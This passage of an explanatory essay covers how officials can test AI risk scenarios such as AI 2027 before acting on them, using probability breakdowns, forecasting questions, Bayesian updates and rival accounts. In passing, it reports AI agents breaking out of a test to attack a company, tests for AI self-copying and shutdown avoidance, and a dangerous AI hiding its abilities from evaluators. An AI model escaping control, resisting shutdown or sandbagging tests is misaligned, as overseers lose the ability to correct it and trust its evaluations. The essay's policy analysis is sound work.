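A historian could credit AI 2027 with any of this only by finding something in the response that these events don't explain. The Hugging Face attack would be enough to explain tighter controls on AI agents. A rule about AI systems that design their own successors would point more towards AI 2027, but Anthropic had also warned in June that AI might soon be able to improve itself. The scenario could plausibly have helped some officials understand the attack faster, as Shell's scenarios are said to have helped its managers recognise the oil shock. Researchers could check this by asking those officials what they had read before July.

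Incidents also prompt new scenarios. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An official frightened by the essay would be reacting to both the real attack and Amodei's takeover scenario, and might not be able to say which mattered more.

Neither changed the White House's position much. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and told a reporter that his concern was what would happen "if we don't win AI". Sixteen months earlier, Vance had cited China as the difficulty with a pause. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on safety audits, but it is voluntary.

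The November elections gave Democrats control of the next Congress. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the voter backlash. He works for 80,000 Hours, which made the documentary about AI 2027, but he doesn't claim that the scenario swung any votes. In December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) cited AI models that had "gone rogue with unauthorized cyberattacks" as a reason for lawmakers' concern. If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, the sponsors' early drafts and letters will be better evidence of what influenced them than the match between the law's date and the scenario's title.

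## How can a scenario be checked before it guides policy?

Suppose a health minister reads a story set in 2029 in which criminals download a powerful AI model, remove its safeguards and use it to shut down a third of the country's hospitals for a week. The minister wants to ban the release of such models, and an official has a few days to find out whether the story is a good reason for a ban.

### Taking the story apart

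An official checking a scenario should first find out what kind it is. If the authors offer it as their best guess, the official can ask how likely they think it is. If they wrote it as a warning, they may have chosen the ending first and never considered how probable it was. If it belongs to a set, the official should read the other scenarios too.

Who paid for the scenario also matters. If the funder was a company that sells security software to hospitals, the scenario could still be right, but the company gains if readers think hospitals are easy to attack. Someone with nothing to sell should check any claim that they are.

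The official then lists only the steps the ending depends on. IFP, an American think tank, took a similar approach to a July 2026 letter in which over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP divided the letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that preparing to pace it is a good response. It found evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but much less understanding of how far automation would speed AI up or how dangerous it would be. Readers who accepted or rejected the whole letter would have missed this difference. Despite the uncertainty, IFP supported some preparation.

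The hospital story has four steps. The official gives each one a probability, assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| A developer releases a model that can break into hospital systems | 60% |
| Criminals remove its safeguards | 90% |
| Many hospitals still have the weaknesses it exploits | 50% |
| The attack spreads faster than hospitals can contain it | 30% |

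Multiplying these probabilities gives the story a chance of about 8 per cent. But hospitals could also shut down in other ways. Thieves might steal a model that its developer never released, a hostile government might use its own model, or skilled criminals might manage without AI. If these routes add another 10 percentage points, the total chance of a shutdown is about 18 per cent.

Last, the official asks which policy would change if a step failed. A perfect ban would remove the first step and cut the total from 18 per cent to 10. If better backup systems halved the chance of a shutdown by any route, they would cut the total to 9 per cent, slightly better than the ban. If no developer was going to release such a model anyway, the ban would achieve nothing, but the backups would still cut the remaining 10 per cent to 5.

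All these numbers are guesses, but the calculation shows which ones could change the choice. With the other figures unchanged, the ban prevents more shutdowns than the backups do only if the chance of a release is above about 74 per cent. The official should therefore spend much of the remaining time on the first step, perhaps by asking developers what they plan to release.

Nobody appears to have tested whether officials who follow this whole procedure make better decisions. Some evidence supports breaking a question into parts. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) report in *A Better Crystal Ball* that the best forecasters in a tournament run for American intelligence did this, looked up how often similar events had happened, and kept updating their estimates. These forecasters were also unusually open-minded and good with numbers, so breaking questions into parts may not explain all of their success.

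### Questions with early answers

A minister who can wait may get better evidence as events unfold. Scoblic and Tetlock propose turning each scenario into a cluster of short-term forecasting questions whose answers would suggest which future is coming. They think scenarios are too broad to act on and single forecasts too narrow. The questions have to be short-term because good forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away.

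Their example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, called Triumphant, Ascendant, Stagnant and Imploding China. For Triumphant China, they suggest asking whether China will control the Taiwanese-held island of Itu Aba on 31 December 2020, whether the Chinese economy will grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023, and when China's international television network will have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America.

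Each forecasting question has to pass the "clairvoyance test": someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, while "Will I fall in love?" is too vague. This precision makes it harder for analysts to treat whatever happens as a sign of the future they already expect. US intelligence agencies have used lists of warning signs since the early 1960s, but a list helps only once one of the signs appears. A forecast can help earlier. For example, the US Navy could respond if good forecasters raised their estimate of the chance of China taking Taiwan from 10 to 20 per cent.

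The questions also have to be informative, and the one about whether China's economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023 was not. Annual growth had not been that high since 2010, so it was unlikely in any scenario. Suppose it had a 3 per cent chance in a Triumphant future and a 0.5 per cent chance otherwise. An analyst who gave that future a 25 per cent chance would have lowered the estimate only to about 24.5 per cent after seeing actual growth of about 5 per cent.

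### Working out what a sign means

The labour ministry in the earlier example had to prepare for a fast, a steady or a stalled future. Suppose it gives a 30 per cent chance to the whole family of futures in which AI quickly replaces a large share of office workers. Its early sign is a fall in office vacancies at companies that are growing and spending more on AI. It thinks this sign has an 80 per cent chance of appearing if the fast family is true and a 30 per cent chance otherwise. Out of 100 possible futures:

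| | Sign appears | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast family | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| All other futures | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

If the ministry sees the sign, it is in one of 45 futures, of which 24 are fast, so the chance of the fast family rises from 30 per cent to about 53 per cent. If the deadline passes without the sign, the chance falls to 6 in 55, or about 11 per cent.

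If the fast future has a 53 per cent chance, the large retraining scheme beats the small one on average, using the earlier scores, as long as the ministry gives the stalled future less than about a 27 per cent chance. The sign would therefore be a reason to reconsider the large scheme, but it would not prove that the fast future had arrived.

The ministry can also revise its estimates before the sign appears. It currently puts the chance of seeing the sign at 45 per cent. If good forecasters put it at 60 per cent, the chance of the fast family rises to about 36 per cent.

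A ministry can divide probabilities among a set of scenarios only if the scenarios don't overlap. Britain's Government Office for Science says the government's five AI scenarios are not mutually exclusive and expects the real future to include elements of each, so an official can't divide 100 per cent among them. The official can instead estimate the probability of a specific outcome, such as AI doing most remote work by 2030.

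The estimate also depends on how well the sign distinguishes between the families. A fall in all office vacancies, which the ministry has already rejected as a sign, might be 80 per cent likely in the fast family and 70 per cent likely otherwise. Seeing it would raise the estimate only from 30 per cent to 33. A second sign as informative as the original one would raise the estimate from 53 per cent to about 75, but only if the two signs were independent, unlike two newspaper reports of the same company's redundancies.

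*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends choosing concrete triggers for revising plans. One of its examples is AI independently completing software projects that take several weeks, which officials could define precisely enough to use. Another example, AI "substantially" automating more than half of AI research, would be much harder to use because officials would depend on AI companies to measure it and people would disagree about what "substantially" meant.

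### Evidence for question clusters

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether experts could write more informative questions about AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and turned the suggested signs into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their forecast of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A sign scored well if it would change the forecast a lot and had a reasonable chance of appearing.

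The experts' questions about events up to 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. This is encouraging, but the platforms were not trying to find informative questions, and the panel had only eight people. The forecasters were also predicting how they would change their minds, and nobody can check those predictions until the questions start to resolve in 2030.

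The best question scored only about 6 per cent of the maximum, which is the score for a question whose answer would reveal whether the extinction happens. It asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, but these events would come rather late to serve as an early sign. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast four of the most informative signs together with the long-term question, which asks whether AI will reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100 and could hardly be scored if the answer were yes.

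Early signs are even less useful for settling strong disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. By the end, the median worried participant gave AI a 20 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave it 0.12 per cent.

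The two groups looked for signs by 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether testers would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed mainly about what would happen after that, and little evidence about it could appear by 2030. The funder's staff helped choose the worried group, so other worried experts might have been easier to persuade.

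A test for dangerous abilities can also fail because, as AI 2027 describes, a dangerous AI may hide what it can do. If such an AI can pass the test as easily as a safe one, officials learn almost nothing from a pass.

However, officials don't always need to settle such an argument. One sceptic in the study thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of most people dying was 1 per cent or 25 per cent. If both sides would support a measure, a ministry can adopt it without waiting until 2030.

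A deeper objection is that nobody knows the probabilities that the method needs. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) report that several of the six commentaries on their proposal expressed doubt that scenarios and probabilities could be combined under such deep uncertainty. The labour ministry can at least test how much its guesses matter. If the sign were 60 per cent likely in the fast family and 40 per cent likely otherwise, seeing it would raise the probability of the fast family from 30 per cent to 39. If the figures were 90 and 10, the probability would rise to 79 per cent. A policy that makes sense at both 39 and 79 per cent doesn't depend on which of these guesses is right. If only one of those results would justify the policy, the ministry should admit that it doesn't have enough evidence to decide.

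### How far from the present?

Montgomery and Nelson offer rules for people who commission and read scenarios about AI and security. They want planners to consider several scenarios, including ordinary ones, and not to treat any as typical. Planners should say when an idea comes from fiction, put it into a specific scenario, and be wary of stories that rely mainly on fear. Scenario writers should know the subject, and planners should keep track of existing threats alongside the imagined ones.

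They also ask for a "minimal rewrite of the future", a rule they adapt from guidelines for counterfactual thinking (imagining how events might have gone differently). A scenario should avoid major breaks in technological trends. Their examples of AI predictions that violate this rule include a near-term breakthrough in the scale of quantum computing, the arrival of the "singularity" (runaway technological progress), and machine learning methods or data that do not exist yet.

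The last example has aged badly. Montgomery and Nelson wrote in November 2020, when nobody used the methods that now let AI models reason at length before answering or work for hours as agents. A planner who applied the rule strictly that year would have rejected a story in which AI agents broke out of a test and attacked a company, which happened in July 2026.

Skilled forecasters were also too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines predictions that 169 people made in 2022. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. AI models scored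 much higher than participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

One argument for the rule is that people are bad at predicting breaks from current trends. The CIA's *Limits of Prediction* acknowledges that intelligence analysts do quite well when they extend current trends in a straight line, but that even the most experienced do no better than chance when they forecast a wholly new development. A planner who allows every imaginable break will mostly get scenarios that never happen.

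The rule is also unclear about which trend a scenario should stay close to. Training runs had been getting more expensive for years, so Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of $100 million runs roughly continued that trend. But in 2020, the AI models those runs produced would have looked like a large departure from the present. It would be better to ask authors which trends their scenarios continue, which they break and why, and to keep at least one scenario with a clearly labelled break in any set.

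Montgomery and Nelson's advice about institutions has held up better. They say it is unrealistic to assume that a rival will adopt AI perfectly and completely, and they remind planners that armed forces take time to buy and test new systems. Even if AI models improve faster than forecasters expect, armies may not buy them any faster.

### Making a policy work on paper

These checks test whether a frightening story is believable, but officials should be just as suspicious of the proposed remedy. In October 2025, AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* called on people with AI policy proposals to write a plausible story in which their proposal improves the world. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interest.

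If the government in the hospital story bans the release of powerful models in January, a foreign developer that the ban does not bind could still release one in March. Criminals could download it the same evening, and the hospitals could shut down in June. The earlier calculation assumed a perfect ban. If half of the dangerous releases would come from abroad, the ban would cut the total chance only from 18 per cent to about 14, while the backups would still cut it to 9. The minister could try to persuade other countries to adopt the ban too, but would then need a story about why they agree.

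AI Futures Project gives the example of people who want to "beat China" to AGI but don't say what the winner should do next. The winner might have a year before China caught up, and could spend it sabotaging Chinese computers, negotiating or doing nothing. The group also found a gap in its own plan, which called for the United States and China to agree to a pause. It realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist, so it added a crash programme to develop it.

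The group's case against making AI companies liable for harm is weaker. The group imagines liability law in the world of AI 2027 and concludes that it would do little to help once OpenBrain must decide whether to stop using Agent-4. But liability might still prevent an attack like the one on the hospitals, and a policy can be worth having even if it doesn't solve the hardest problem in a scenario. The group accepts that testing policies this way works best for grand plans.

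A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project site objected that leaders such as Trump do not reliably follow their country's interests. The reply was that a plan may depend on a leader acting against those interests, but its author should then explain why the leader would. Another commenter pointed out that many scenarios assume someone has the authority to order a pause and enforce it. Checking for this assumption is useful for the hospital ban too, since the health minister has no power over the foreign developer.

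A story in which a policy works is not enough to show that the policy is good. The group compares such a story to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand but which isn't enough to earn the builder the contract. A skilled writer can make a bad policy succeed in a story by having everyone else react conveniently, and may become more confident in the policy as a result. An opponent of the policy should therefore get a turn at deciding what happens next in the story.

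Scenario scrutiny appears to be untested. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) describes the most similar method, which compares policies on political manipulation, unemployment and sensational news. An AI model rewrites short stories about these harms as if certain policies were in force, and another scores how severe and widespread the harm now seems, imitating ratings by members of the public. The method can search a huge number of policy combinations, since 31 possible measures against political manipulation can be combined in over two billion ways. But the scores estimate how much harm people would perceive, not how much would occur. The rewritten stories may also rest on the assumption that the policies work, which scenario scrutiny is supposed to challenge.

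### Rival accounts and public grades

An official can also read a serious account that reaches a different conclusion. The best-known rival to AI 2027 is the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month, April 2025, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the economy greatly, but over decades, because companies and public services are slow to reorganise their work around a new technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They would rather make society more resilient to attacks and accidents than restrict who may have powerful AI.

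An official can compare AI 2027 with Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" by asking where they would lead a government to expect different things. A month-by-month comparison isn't possible because the essay makes an argument and doesn't give a dated sequence of events. Rising test scores don't help to decide between the two, because both allow for AI to keep improving at tests. It would be more useful to check whether AI lets a company do several times as much research with the same staff and computing power. AI 2027 predicts this and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it, but outsiders would find it hard to measure.

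The rivals also agree on some policies. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the AI 2027 authors jointly published a list of shared views, including that governments need to track the AI industry better. Agreement between such opposed groups is a good reason to start with better tracking, though both could be wrong.

Reading two accounts can also mislead, because a reader may assume that the truth lies halfway between them, even though AI progress could instead stall altogether. In the experiments described earlier, reading several scenarios helped transport planners but led some of Tetlock's experts to believe too many futures at once.

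Publicly grading a scenario's predictions helps counter people's tendency to remember the ones that came true and forget the rest. Later readers can check the published grades for AI 2027's first year, but grades arrive after the first policy decisions and cover the easiest predictions first. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much a group's accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in its forecast for 2100.

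The checks differ in what they cost and in how much evidence supports them:

| Check | Bias it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of scenario and funder | Mistaking advocacy for a forecast | An hour or two; may lead readers to dismiss a sound warning | Recommended only |
| Steps, probabilities and other routes | Finding a detailed story too likely | A few days; false precision | Good forecasters break questions down; whole procedure untested |
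| Question clusters | Noticing only signs that fit the story | Many hours of expert time | Small test of how informative questions seem; no outcomes before 2030 |
| Minimal rewrite | Attention to exotic dangers | May exclude real breaks | Recommended only; forecasters have since underestimated AI |
| Scenario scrutiny | Vague optimism about a policy | Time to write; attachment to one story | Recommended only |
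| Rival accounts | Fixing on one future | Believing too much of both | Mixed results from experiments with several scenarios |
| Public grading | Remembering only the successes | Comes late and covers the easy part first | Tested for short forecasts, not for whole scenarios |

An official who has only an afternoon should list the steps in the scenario and look for other routes to the same outcome. In the hospital story, that was enough to show that the ban depended on a release the minister had taken for granted. A question cluster is worth the effort mainly when the government can delay a decision or reverse it later, because otherwise the answers will come too late to use.
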